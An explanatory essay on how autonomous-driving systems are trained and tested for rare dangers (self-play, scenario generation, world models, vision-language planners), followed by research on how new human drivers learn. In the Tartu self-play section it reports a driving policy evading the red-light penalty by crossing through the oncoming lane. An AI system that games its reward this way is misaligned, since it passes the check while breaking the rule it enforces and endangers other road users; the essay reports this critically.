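On NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, the original model scored 37.7 out of 100. Further training without unsafe paths raised the score to 38.2, and NegWAM, with the same amount of training, reached 40.4. Repulsion alone gave 39.1 and ranking alone 38.8. The researchers tried different settings on these same test scenes, so the best figure is probably somewhat too high, but every setting they list scored at least 39.0. They also used the test's scoring rules to pick out the unsafe paths, which is another reason for caution.

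The individual scores suggest that the network learned mainly to stay on the road. In the initial scenes, the share of plans that did so rose from 88.7% to 94.4%. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell slightly, from 96.8 to 96.6 in the initial scenes and from 79.5 to 79.2 in the simulated follow-up scenes. One likely reason is that a path within a metre of the expert's is more likely to clip a kerb than hit another road user. Zhang and colleagues show one scene in which someone opens the door of a parked car, and the original model plans to pass close by while NegWAM moves further out. But this is a single chosen example, and the overall collision scores did not improve.

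The results were also uneven when the two models drove in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that neither had trained on. NegWAM scored higher overall, at 30.6 against 27.2, entirely because of the easy scenes, where it scored 81.7 against 64.0. It scored slightly lower than the other model in medium scenes, and also lower in hard scenes (14.2 against 16.1) and extreme ones (10.8 against 12.6). Training on unsafe paths near the expert's seems to have made the model more precise in manageable situations without preparing it for the most dangerous ones.

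### Recovery without recovery demonstrations

Unlike ChauffeurNet's M0, the policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, a September 2026 report, sometimes recovered even though it had not trained on recovery demonstrations. One possible reason is how the CARLA demonstrations began.

The author collected 448 drives, most of them 30 seconds long, by placing a car on the road and letting CARLA's autopilot take over. Each drive started up to 25 centimetres to one side of the lane's centre and up to 3 degrees off its direction. This was meant to vary the routes, but it also made many drives open with a small correction as the autopilot straightened the car. In theory, demonstrations like these can show a policy how to respond when the car is slightly off-centre, which perfectly centred ones leave undetermined. They might also have weakened misleading links between the car's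 past motion and the autopilot's actions.

It is unknown whether such small corrections explain how the policy recovered from outside the lane. The simulator also gave the policy the positions of 25 points along the centre of the lane ahead, calculated from an exact map and the car's exact location. These points still showed where the lane was when the car strayed. Markers for the route also appeared in the camera images by mistake. A policy that had learned to steer towards the points could return to the road without having learned much from the images about how to recover.

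M0's results suggest that route information alone may not be enough, since M0 also received a map and its intended route. But the two systems differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion. M0 had to recover on the approach to a bend, in some cases at high speed, while the CARLA policy learned from drives at a steady 18 mph. The author also noticed the CARLA recoveries only while watching, and gave no count of how often the policy failed to recover.

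The planned experiment would compare policies trained with and without varied starts, and one trained on explicit recovery demonstrations. Each policy would start 1 to 3 metres off-centre and up to 30 degrees off course, and have five seconds to get back. A second experiment would remove the lane points from the inputs to test the other explanation. Neither experiment would show how the policy responds to a hazard, because the training drives had no traffic or pedestrians and the autopilot braked in only 2% of the recorded moments.

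## Simulated danger and general knowledge as substitutes for real experience

Altered recordings can show a car drifting towards danger, but they don't contain a child who suddenly runs into the road. A simulator can add one without putting anybody at risk, but somebody still has to decide how the child moves, what the car's sensors would detect and what happens if the car fails to brake. Developers are trying three substitutes for real danger: practice in simulated traffic, artificial sensor data, and knowledge that networks have learned from text and general video.

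### Searching for traffic that a policy handles badly

A simulation that copied real traffic faithfully would be just as uneventful. *Scenario generation* avoids this by searching for traffic behaviour that the current driving policy handles badly. A traffic model proposes plausible actions for a nearby car, software estimates how dangerous each would be, and training uses the dangerous ones more often.

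Suppose a traffic model gives a neighbouring car a 99% chance of staying in its lane and a 1% chance of cutting in sharply. The driving policy crashes in 40% of the cut-ins and 0.1% of the other cases. A generator that picks each behaviour in proportion to its probability times the crash risk will put a cut-in into about 80% of training drives. Once the policy crashes in only 2% of cut-ins, their share falls to about 17%, which leaves more drives for other situations the policy handles badly. Weighting by probability keeps the generator from filling the training drives with things that real drivers almost never do.

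Real crashes can also guide the search. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which starts with a model of ordinary traffic and steers it towards patterns found in crash records, because the records are too few, too uneven and too varied in format to train a traffic model directly. CrashSim is also designed to keep the mix of crash types realistic. Its scenarios can help prepare a policy for other people's mistakes, but the policy may have weaknesses of its own that human crash records don't reveal.

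*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder the generated traffic can be. The researchers took 500 short recordings from a Waymo dataset, set 100 aside for testing and made more dangerous versions of them. A policy trained with SAC, the reinforcement learning method that BC-SAC builds on, collided in 21.2% of the test scenes with the original traffic and 43.8% with the dangerous traffic. Their method, SAGE, reduced these figures to 8.8% and 13.2%. The figures are useful only for comparing methods, because a real car that hit something in 8.8% of ordinary scenes would be unusable.

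### A pedestrian behind a truck

SAGE trains a policy by letting an expert take over when danger seems near. Several networks predict what will happen next, and the software combines their predictions into a risk score, which Hu and colleagues call "fear":

F = β · c + (1 − β) · σ

Here c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ is the networks' uncertainty, and β sets their relative weight. With β at 0.5, a violation probability of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.7 give a score F of 0.4, so an unfamiliar situation can trigger a takeover even when the predicted risk is low. The expert takes control when F passes a threshold, which drops when recent predictions have been poor. The policy then trains on the expert's actions, with more weight on those it estimates to be better than its own.

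One of the tests closely resembles the parked van case. In the CARLA simulator, a pedestrian steps out from in front of a truck at the roadside, which hides them until there is little time to react. The policy receives the distance to the nearest object in each of 36 directions, the car's speed, and the distance and direction to its goal. Every half second it chooses one of nine manoeuvres. The expert had learned from human demonstrations and corrections, using Kelly and colleagues' version of DAgger.

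A policy trained by reinforcement learning alone still had collisions in this scene after long practice. With expert takeovers, the policy improved more steadily and kept a larger time margin before a possible collision. Simulating a danger may therefore not be enough, because the learner also has to discover a good response, which an expert can supply. However, Hu and colleagues support this with training curves and sample drives from one type of scene. A policy could do well there by learning to associate this particular truck with a pedestrian, and they don't report how it handled other hidden hazards.

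### GIGAFLOW

In *self-play*, many copies of a policy drive among each other and all learn from the results, without needing an expert or a script. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, in which the traffic improves along with the policy, making the interactions harder.

The largest demonstration for driving is GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple and described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). Training used no human driving data. One network with about six million parameters controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 of them in each simulated world and 38,400 worlds running at once. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The simulator costs less than $5 per million km.

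Each copy of the policy earns reward for reaching its goal and keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, traffic violations and harsh movements. The weights on these terms vary at random from copy to copy, so some copies drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each copy receives its own weights as an input but not those of the other copies, so it has to drive among them without knowing how they will behave. The policy thus gains experience with reckless drivers that nobody recorded or scripted.

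GIGAFLOW still has a version of the curse of rarity. As the policy improves, most of its simulated driving becomes routine, and routine moments contribute almost nothing to learning. The training method compares how well each action turned out with what a second network had predicted, and discards up to 80% of the examples because their results were close to the prediction. This works only because the simulator produces many surprising moments.

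The trained policy beat the best earlier systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax tests without training on any of them. In Waymax, which uses scenes from real Waymo recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because simulated traffic drove into the car or because the scene began with a collision already in progress. In nuPlan, it collided in 15 of 1,118 scenes, and the researchers blamed all 15 on invalid starts, sensor noise or other road users.

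In a longer test within GIGAFLOW itself, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with a US average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But for this test they reduced the random disturbances and set every driver to put safety first. The figure therefore measures how rarely cautious copies of one policy hit each other, and avoiding such copies is much easier than driving among people.

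Self-play may not cover a case like a child running into the road well, because most pedestrians in self-play lose reward if a car hits them and so have a reason to look out for it. About 20% of the policy's recorded infractions in CARLA involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to the car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the benchmark, and argue that avoiding such collisions would require extreme specialisation in that one scenario. Some of these collisions may well be unavoidable by the time the pedestrian appears, but a real child may not react either, and a careful driver would already have slowed down.

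### Traffic that cooperates too much

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. The table compares GIGAFLOW's results with those of the better of their two policies in Waymax. The CARLA scores are out of 100.

| Test | GIGAFLOW | Tartu policy |
|---|---|---|
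| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 23 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 2.20% |

This was not an exact replication. The Tartu policy had about a tenth as many parameters, trained on 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500, and had never driven on CARLA's maps. Many of the points it lost in CARLA were for breaking traffic rules, and it collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did.

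The simulator penalised the policy for crossing a line on the road while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the policy avoided the penalty by driving round the line through the oncoming lane.

They also set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road met one coming from a side road. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the other. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The copies had learned to avoid each other in a way that doesn't follow the traffic code, and a human driver on the side road would not know about it.

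The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. When someone was crossing at a crosswalk, it stopped for them in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and passed in front of them in 15%. The reward included nothing about yielding to pedestrians.

The researchers gave each driver a random collision penalty between 0 and 1. At the end of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver with a penalty below 0.1, compared with the roughly 19% expected if collisions had involved random pairs of drivers. Giving the other driver a higher penalty made little difference, so a careful driver could not fully make up for a careless one.

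Longer training doesn't necessarily stop a planner from depending on cooperative traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested planners trained by self-play for up to 100 billion steps. Those trained with a simple reward almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of themselves, but they did worse among cars that followed a standard traffic formula, and more training did not close the gap. The paper describes GIGAFLOW's random reward weights as an effective but resource-intensive remedy.

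Human behaviour is harder to supply through simulation. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained purely for reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people, and uses a model of human driving to keep them closer to human habits. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a small amount of human driving data to self-play for a similar purpose. Both approaches again depend to some extent on recordings, but the recordings only have to show how people normally drive, because the simulator can supply the danger.

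### Generating what the sensors would record

GIGAFLOW's policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some noise and gaps, so it never has to recognise a child's feet under a van. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies self-play to simple rendered images, but faster simulators generally produce less realistic pictures. A *world model* is a learned simulator that takes past sensor recordings and a proposed action and predicts the next recordings. It can produce realistic pictures without anyone building the scene by hand.

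In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images with matching lidar data, the distances its cars measure with lasers. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes how Waymo built it from Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce data in the form its sensors record. Because Genie 3 has learned from much more than driving, Waymo can generate scenes its fleet has never encountered, such as an elephant in the road, a tornado or a flooded neighbourhood.

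Engineers can change what the Waymo car does in a simulated scene, or rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users. They can also set the weather or create a whole new scene by describing it in words, and they can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

According to The Decoder, the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how closely the generated scenes match reality. A simulated elephant that looks convincing isn't enough for training if it moves wrongly or disappears when the car is about to hit it.

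### Whether a world model can imagine a crash

World models trained on safe driving have much the same gap as policies trained on it. Their training data shows what happens when a driver brakes in time, but not what happens when the driver doesn't. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) found in *ReSim* that such models tend to generate safe but inaccurate futures. In their tests, Vista, a well-known driving world model, did not follow an instruction to steer off the road.

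ReSim began as a general text-to-video generator. Its developers trained it on about 4 million clips of driving from the web and 85,000 from NAVSIM, then added 88,000 from the CARLA simulator. Some of the CARLA clips came from a competent driving program. In others, software chose the steering and speed at random, which produced crashes and departures from the road that real recordings lack.

They tested whether these extra clips made the model better at choosing between two planned paths. For each path, ReSim generated a video of the result, and another network, trained on CARLA's penalties for bad driving, scored the video. The test used 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies failed and the other succeeded:

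| Way of choosing a path | NAVSIM score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always use the same policy | 47–48 |
| Choose with Vista | 59.2 |
| Average the two paths | 66.8 |
| Choose with ReSim, no CARLA clips | 69.7 |
| Choose with ReSim, CARLA clips included | 74.1 |
| Always choose the better path | 94.2 |

Choosing a path with Vista gave worse results than averaging the paths. The CARLA clips added 4.4 points, so ReSim had not learned everything it needed about bad driving from general video and millions of driving clips. But even the best version fell far short of always choosing the best path. The random driving in CARLA also mainly shows the car's own mistakes, and shows less of what other people might do.

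*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (November 2026) tested collisions more directly. The researchers selected 100 dashcam videos of real crashes. They gave each world model one frame from shortly before the impact and the path the car then took, and had it generate the rest of the video. They then watched the generated videos to see whether a collision occurred.

Starting half a second before the crash, Vista produced a collision in 9% of the scenes and another model, GEM, in 12%. A new model trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving produced one in 86%. When Vista and GEM did not produce a collision, the car often slowed or turned away from the path it was supposed to follow, or the other vehicle matched its speed so that the gap never closed. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished. The models also differ in design, so the accident videos may not explain the whole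 difference.

The new model, which the researchers call a neutral world model, was trained on 6,194 crash clips and about 9,400 clips of ordinary driving. Crashes are far rarer in real driving, so this mixture could have taught the model to expect them everywhere. In 50 uneventful clips from the same accident collection, it produced a false collision in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. In 100 clips from nuScenes, no model produced false collisions in more than 1%.

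Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be high for a warning system. At the 100-Car study's rate, about one five-second stretch of driving in 41,000 contains a near-crash, so a false alarm in 1% of stretches would mean around 400 for each near-crash. False collisions do less harm if the car uses the model only to compare possible paths, because they change the decision only when they make the better path look worse.

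The paper also tested such comparisons with a real van. A person drove the van while a dummy on a wheeled cart crossed in front of it, in some trials from behind a parked vehicle. At ten moments in each of six trials, the world models had to choose between continuing and braking. Once the dummy had started to cross, the neutral model always chose braking, but Vista did so only 30% of the time. Before the crossing, Vista always correctly chose to continue, while the neutral model chose braking unnecessarily at 3 of 30 moments, all just before the dummy moved.

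This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns a danger that is already visible. It doesn't show that the neutral model, which has only a forward-facing camera to work from, can anticipate a child who is still hidden. The model also takes about 23 seconds to generate 25 frames, so a car couldn't use it while driving. It may be more immediately useful for training and for checking policies before they drive.

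A developer can also tell the neutral model where other road users should go. The researchers took these movements from STRIVE, a scenario generator that sends another road user into the car's path and also works out how the car could escape. The generated videos followed the movements closely for vehicles and somewhat less closely for pedestrians. Using a scenario generator to determine what happens is sensible because the world model then only has to show it.

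The crash itself may still look wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, check generated collisions against basic physics, using about 25,000 simulated and 12,000 real collision sequences. One of their measures is the change in total momentum divided by the sum of the vehicles' momentum magnitudes before impact:

J = |p_after − p_before| / Σ mᵢ|vᵢ|

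Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second hits an identical stationary car. If the first car stops and the second moves off at 12 metres per second, 40% of the momentum has disappeared and J is 0.4. In a real collision, J should be close to zero over the brief moment of impact. Chen and colleagues also check for kinetic energy that appears from nowhere and for vehicles that change identity. They found that videos of high visual quality often broke these laws severely.

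A policy learning to avoid crashes mainly needs a simulation that is accurate in the seconds before impact and registers whether a crash occurs. Wrong physics after the impact would be more harmful if the policy had to choose the less severe of two unavoidable crashes or stay in control after a light collision.

### Waymo's simulator and its onboard check

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Waymo says that replaying recordings is not enough because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car, a problem that also affected Lu and colleagues' tests of BC-SAC. In closed-loop simulation, other road users react when the car brakes or swerves. Waymo uses it for reinforcement learning and to find and test rare events before its cars meet them on the road.

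An AI system called the Waymo Critic looks for poor driving in millions of road miles each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo keeps it separate from the driving system so that the driving system does not evaluate its own driving. The Critic also helps engineers spend their time on the hardest cases.

Waymo supplements training with a separate validation layer in its cars, which checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a backstop if a path breaks one of these limits or risks a collision. It can protect against some situations the main system never learned to handle, because a rule against hitting an object works without examples of collisions.

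But the layer is also partly learned, and it needs accurate information. If neither system detects a child behind a van, a path past the van may satisfy every rule unless the layer also allows for people it can't detect. Waymo gives no figures on how often the layer intervenes or how often it misses a dangerous path, so outsiders can't easily assess how much it contributes to safety.

### Knowledge from text and general video

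A driving manual can warn, without showing a single example, that children may run out from behind parked vehicles. *Vision-language models*, which are networks trained on both images and text, may already contain many warnings like this. Given a camera image, these models can describe the scene, predict what might happen next and recommend what to do.

Developers have connected these models to driving in several ways, some of which Xu and colleagues summarise in their paper on Waymo's dataset of rare scenes. DriveVLM reasons step by step in words before it plans. DriveGPT4 answers questions about the car's actions and predicts its control signals. EMMA builds on Google's Gemini and treats planning, object detection and understanding the road as language tasks, so that one network can use knowledge from all of them. Waymo gives the example of a police officer who directs traffic by hand at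 the site of a collision. General knowledge about police officers and accidents should help a car work out what the gestures mean in that scene.

A model with general knowledge of a danger may still drive badly around it. For example, it may correctly output that a child could be behind a van, then plan to pass at the usual speed because its driving examples never connected such warnings with slowing down. Those examples are mostly the same uneventful recordings used to train other policies. General knowledge should therefore help most when a scene is unusual but the right manoeuvre is ordinary, such as stopping for an officer's raised hand. It is much less useful for swerving at the limit of the tyres' grip.

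Waymo's dataset should be a good place to look for an advantage from general knowledge, because its scenes are rare. When Xu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how unusual each test scene was, it rated the dataset's scenes as clearly more unusual than those in other popular driving datasets. The strongest entries on the public leaderboard included vision-language models, but also diffusion planners and more conventional image networks, so general knowledge was evidently not essential for a competitive score. However, the leaderboard is a weak test of that knowledge, because it is open-loop and the recorded car has often begun to respond before the tested moment.

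General video can also be a direct source of driving knowledge. Yang, Chitta and colleagues gave ReSim recent camera images and a general command such as "turn left", but no path to follow. ReSim generated a video of what would happen next, and a second network turned it into a path. This method scored 86.6 on NAVSIM's standard test, against 84.6 for the best earlier planner based on a world model and 84.0 for a conventional one. When the second network used real video of what happened next, the score was 90.8. The gains are useful, but the driving was mostly ordinary, so they don't show that a model can handle emergencies.

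### A small policy against Alpamayo

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models combine a vision-language model with a path planner, and can generate text explaining why the car is about to take an action. Alpamayo 1 learned from 80,000 hours of selected driving. If general knowledge and a lot of data made up for missing experience, it should beat a small policy that had neither.

In November 2026 the research group KE:SAI released a small policy that scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in the AlpaSim simulator. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that the policy has 68 million parameters, uses a front camera and no language model, and trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings in less than a day on one eight-processor machine. With the same settings, it was also competitive on five other benchmarks with the best published policies that had learned only by imitating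 people.

KE:SAI attributes much of this to preventing two shortcuts. One is the copycat problem, which here makes a policy keep its current speed and brake too late when the car ahead slows down. The other is steering straight towards the points that mark the route, even if a point lies off the road.

The training therefore introduces the tempting inputs late:

1. The network learns to recognise the road and other road users from camera images, without the car's speed or any route points.
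2. A planner joins the network and learns to drive, now with the speed but still without route points.
3. The planner learns to use up to three route points, while the image network stays fixed. Training hides each point 91% of the time, so about 75% of examples have none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75).

The planner is a diffusion planner, so at a fork it can pick one road instead of steering between the two.

The result weakens the case that a driving policy needs general knowledge, but only for the kind of driving that AlpaSim tests. KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped the policy adapt to the simulator's images. The policies also differ in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of language.

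The small policy probably had very little experience of danger. At the 100-Car study's rate of one near-crash every 57 hours, its 1,800 hours of driving would contain about 32 near-crashes, and Alpamayo's 80,000 hours about 1,400. Alpamayo's data may contain more because, according to KE:SAI, NVIDIA probably selected them from over a million hours. If the small policy can still win with so few examples, either it learned to respond to danger mostly from ordinary braking and steering, or the simulated scenes seldom required more than that. Testing both policies on the same scenes of hidden pedestrians and other emergencies would help to tell these explanations apart.

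## What people learn, and do not learn, from uneventful driving

KE:SAI's small policy learned from 1,800 hours of driving, which is little for a machine but a lot for a person. Liu and Feng observe that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and they hope that machines with better reasoning could also learn from little data. A learner's hours contain almost no danger, and the crash records of new drivers give some idea of how well such training prepares people for danger.

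### The first months alone

A team led by Pnina Gershon used in-car cameras and software to record 90 teenagers in Virginia from their learner's permits through their first year of driving alone. NICHD, the US child-health institute whose researchers took part, summarises the results in *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license*. The teenagers were eight times as likely to have a crash or near-crash in their first three months alone as in their last three months under supervision. With an adult beside them, they had done about as well as the 131 parents the team also recorded in the same cars on similar roads.

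Drivers don't lose skill on the day they get a licence, so the jump in crashes at that point must come from other changes. One is the loss of the supervising adult, who chose the trips, pointed out dangers and discouraged speeding. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016) points out that a supervisor can hide a learner's weaknesses just by controlling the conditions.

Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues (2020), in *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers’ Crash Risk During the First Year*, counted the crashes of what appear to be the same 90 teenagers. During supervised practice, the teenagers averaged 48 hours and 1,259 miles and had nine crashes in total, or one per 12,600 miles. The 82 who completed the study averaged 171 hours and 4,638 miles in their first year of driving alone. They had 49 crashes that damaged property or were serious enough to report to the police, or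 one per 7,800 miles. The crash rate rose by much less than eightfold, but this comparison leaves out near-crashes and covers longer periods, and the nine supervised crashes may include minor bumps.

The crash rate then falls. *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months* (Mayhew, Simpson and Pak, 2003) tracked new drivers' collisions month by month and found the steepest fall in the first six months. Crashes at night, on weekends and involving a single car running off the road fell fastest. Gershon's team, by contrast, saw no fall in crashes and near-crashes over the first year, and took this as a sign that the teenagers were not learning from experience. But their study followed only 90 drivers, and the AAA Foundation's *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics During the Early Months* (2011) reports that studies in several parts of the world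 have found a sharp fall within 6 to 18 months.

The kinds of crash that become rarer suggest what people learn. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, followed drivers for three years after they passed their test. They had fewer and fewer crashes in which they lost control, ran into the vehicle ahead or reversed into something. Crashes in which someone hit them from behind did not become significantly rarer, which suggests that they weren't simply driving less. Crashes in which they failed to give way did not become significantly rarer either, so judging other people's movements at a junction may take longer to learn than controlling the car.

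### Age, risk-taking and easier roads

Growing up explains part of the fall. Mayhew and colleagues note that teenagers' crash rates drop with every year of age. But people hardly mature enough in six months to account for the steep early fall, which happens at whatever age people start driving, according to the AAA Foundation's summary. Younger beginners don't always crash more, either. *Licensing examination and crash outcomes postlicensure in young drivers*, which followed about 130,000 newly licensed drivers in Ohio, reports fewer crashes among those licensed at 16 or 17, who had to take driver training, than among those licensed at 18.

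Risk-taking is a better explanation for the sudden jump. Gershon's teenagers accelerated rapidly, braked suddenly or turned hard four times as often once they drove alone. They did this more on dry roads and in daylight than on wet roads or at night, so they could evidently recognise bad conditions and adjust to them. In Lincoln Daily News' *Teen drivers take more risks after trading learner permits for licenses*, Gershon adds that licensed teenagers drive more safely with a parent in the car, even one who is no longer teaching them. But risk-taking can't explain everything, because boys took more risks than girls once they drove alone, yet had crashes and near-crashes at a similar rate.

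Driving conditions also change as new drivers start going out at night, with friends, and to places they don't know. The National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025), an analysis of two naturalistic driving studies, found that teenagers braked hard more often at night and on unfamiliar routes, and that those with their own car had more safety-critical events than those who shared the family's. An earlier TRL study found that, even after allowing for distance driven, accident rates fell in the second six months, so greater mileage doesn't fully explain the change.

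In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) interviewed new drivers repeatedly. The drivers described changes in their skill, their appetite for thrills and their feelings about their status as drivers. Researchers have trouble separating these causes because so many change at once when a person first drives alone.

### Easy practice, varied practice and mistakes

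Uneventful practice seems to teach something about danger, since more of it seems to have helped learners in Sweden a lot. TRL reports that after Sweden lowered the age for starting to learn from 17.5 to 16, learners practised far more and novice drivers became substantially safer. Ehsani and colleagues cite a Swedish comparison in which teenagers who practised for about 120 hours had a crash rate 46% lower than those who practised for about 50.

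Other results are weaker. TRL calls Norway's experience less encouraging, and an American study of 911 teenagers found no link between miles of practice and later crashes. The National Academies analysis, however, found fewer safety-critical events among teenagers who had practised more, especially girls. All of these results come from comparing people who may have differed from the start, since families that insist on a lot of practice may also raise more careful drivers.

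In Ehsani and colleagues' data, learners who drove on a larger share of days had fewer crashes later, but total hours of practice made no clear difference. The type of practice may matter as well. The Department for Transport's *Cohort II* was a six-year study of British learners. In a later analysis of its data, learners with at least two hours of practice on busy town-centre roads or in poor weather reported fewer crashes than those with none.

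Ehsani and colleagues also counted mistakes in half-minute video clips from the learners' first and last ten hours of practice. Learners who made more car-handling mistakes in the first ten hours crashed less once they drove alone. After allowing for other differences, the researchers found that a learner at the 75th percentile for such mistakes had about half the later crash rate of one at the 25th. They suggest that learners benefit from mistakes that aren't catastrophic. But only 28 of the teenagers crashed, and the researchers examined two dozen possible predictors, so chance may have produced some of the pattern. Sudden braking and hard turns during practice, by contrast, predicted more crashes.

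Simulator experiments test more cleanly whether mistakes help people learn. In one, psychologists gave some people a training run designed to make them err and others a run without such traps. Those who had made errors did better in later tests that resembled the training and used better strategies in an unfamiliar situation. They also ended the training less confident in their driving.

In a second experiment, instead of making errors themselves, people watched a video of a driver who made mistakes or of one who made none. Watching mistakes helped slightly in situations like those in the video but not in a new one, and it didn't affect confidence. This fits Bagnell's remark that nobody learns to drive just by watching someone else. But these experiments measured performance in a simulator soon after training, so they can't show whether the training reduced crashes on the road.

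Practice that is too hard may be as unhelpful as practice that is too easy. Mirman, Curry and colleagues (2017), in *Can Adolescent Drivers’ Motor Vehicle Crash Risk Be Reduced by Pre-Licensure Intervention?*, studied the later crash records of teenagers who had been in experiments with learner drivers. In Claims Journal's *Teen Who Receive Challenging Road Tests May Be Less Prone to Crashes* (2018), Mirman says that practice is unlikely to help if it is much too easy, much too hard or too infrequent. Learners assigned to a demanding road assessment practised more, and in more varied situations.

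### Hidden dangers on a screen

A learner can also study a danger without encountering it. Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT) is a short computer course that shows photographs of a road as a driver would see it. The learner clicks on the places they would look, and the program explains where a hazard could be hidden.

There is good reason to teach drivers to look for hidden hazards. Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, cite an analysis of police reports in which inadequate looking contributed to 43.6% of crashes among drivers aged 16 to 19. Eye tracking in earlier simulator and road studies showed that people who took the training (RAPT) were more likely to look towards hidden hazards.

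Thomas and colleagues then tested whether RAPT prevents crashes. They recruited 5,251 people aged 16 to 18 at six California licensing offices, just after they had passed their road test. Each office alternated between two procedures by week. In one week everyone took a test on nine scenes, did the training and took the test again, and in the next week everyone took only the first test. The training lasted about eight minutes. The researchers then followed both groups' official crash records for a year.

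| New drivers | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, no training | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, RAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 106 | 81 |
| Women | 75 | 84 |
| All | 89 | 82 |

For all drivers together, the difference in crash rates between the trained and untrained groups was small enough to be chance. Trained men had a crash rate 23.7% lower than untrained men, a statistically significant difference. Trained women had a crash rate 10.7% higher than untrained women by the researchers' calculation (12% with the untrained group as the baseline), but that difference could easily be chance.

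Thomas and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the contrast. Young men drive and speed more than young women, so better scanning might help them more, and some earlier research found that men gain more from computer-based training. *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, suggests that women had less to gain because their crash risk was already lower.

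The benefit for men may also not be real. Nobody had expected the sexes to differ, and the statistical test for a difference between them only just reached significance (p = 0.047). Among 16-year-old men, the trained group crashed more, at 96 per 1,000 against 80. Training had no detectable effect on how soon drivers had their first crash.

The test scores don't show how the training might have worked. Trained drivers found an average of 2.0 of the nine hazards before the training and 6.8 afterwards, but they took the same test twice and may have remembered some of the answers. Drivers with better scores did not crash less often. Thomas and colleagues suspect that clicking on photographs is a poor measure of hazard perception, because experienced drivers often do no better at it than novices.

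Crash results like these are unusual. NHTSA describes a review of 19 studies of hazard perception training for young drivers, which all found better skills after training but didn't measure crashes. Better skills don't always lead to fewer crashes. Dutch learners who took hazard-awareness training in a simulator needed fewer hours on the road and passed their driving test in fewer attempts than other learners, but had about as many accidents as the others once they were driving alone.

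A trial in Pennsylvania should provide stronger evidence. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a plan to randomly assign 999 learners aged 16 and 17 to professional on-road lessons, online hazard training or an unrelated online safety course, and to compare their crashes over their first six months with a licence.

### The British test

Britain added hazard perception to its driving test in 2002. Candidates watch 14 video clips and click when they notice a hazard developing, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car pulling out. They earn up to five points for each hazard, with more for an earlier response, and car drivers need 44 points out of 75 to pass. A click before the scoring period begins earns nothing. The test therefore rewards responding to a hazard that has begun to develop, and may not reward caution beside a parked van before anything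 has moved.

TRL had found beforehand that trained learners could reach scores similar to those of experienced drivers. The best-known estimate of the effect on safety is an 11% reduction in certain types of accident. The test developers' university reported it in a case study written to demonstrate the value of their work for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. The figure is an association, so other changes in how people learned to drive may have contributed to the reduction.

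Extra training on top of the compulsory test has done less well. Driver2020 was a trial of five measures for young drivers, including additional hazard perception training. The Department for Transport's *Driver 2020 evaluation* (2025) reports that the trial recruited more than 28,000 people aged 17 to 24. Road Safety GB's *Research finds voluntary inventions unlikely to succeed at improving young/novice driver safety* explains that researchers assigned them at random to a control group or to an offer of one of the measures. The main conclusion is that voluntary measures are unlikely to make young drivers safer. Because people could ignore the offer, the trial is a better test of offering hazard training than of completing it. Participants would also have had to prepare for the compulsory test, so the extra training may have had little to add.

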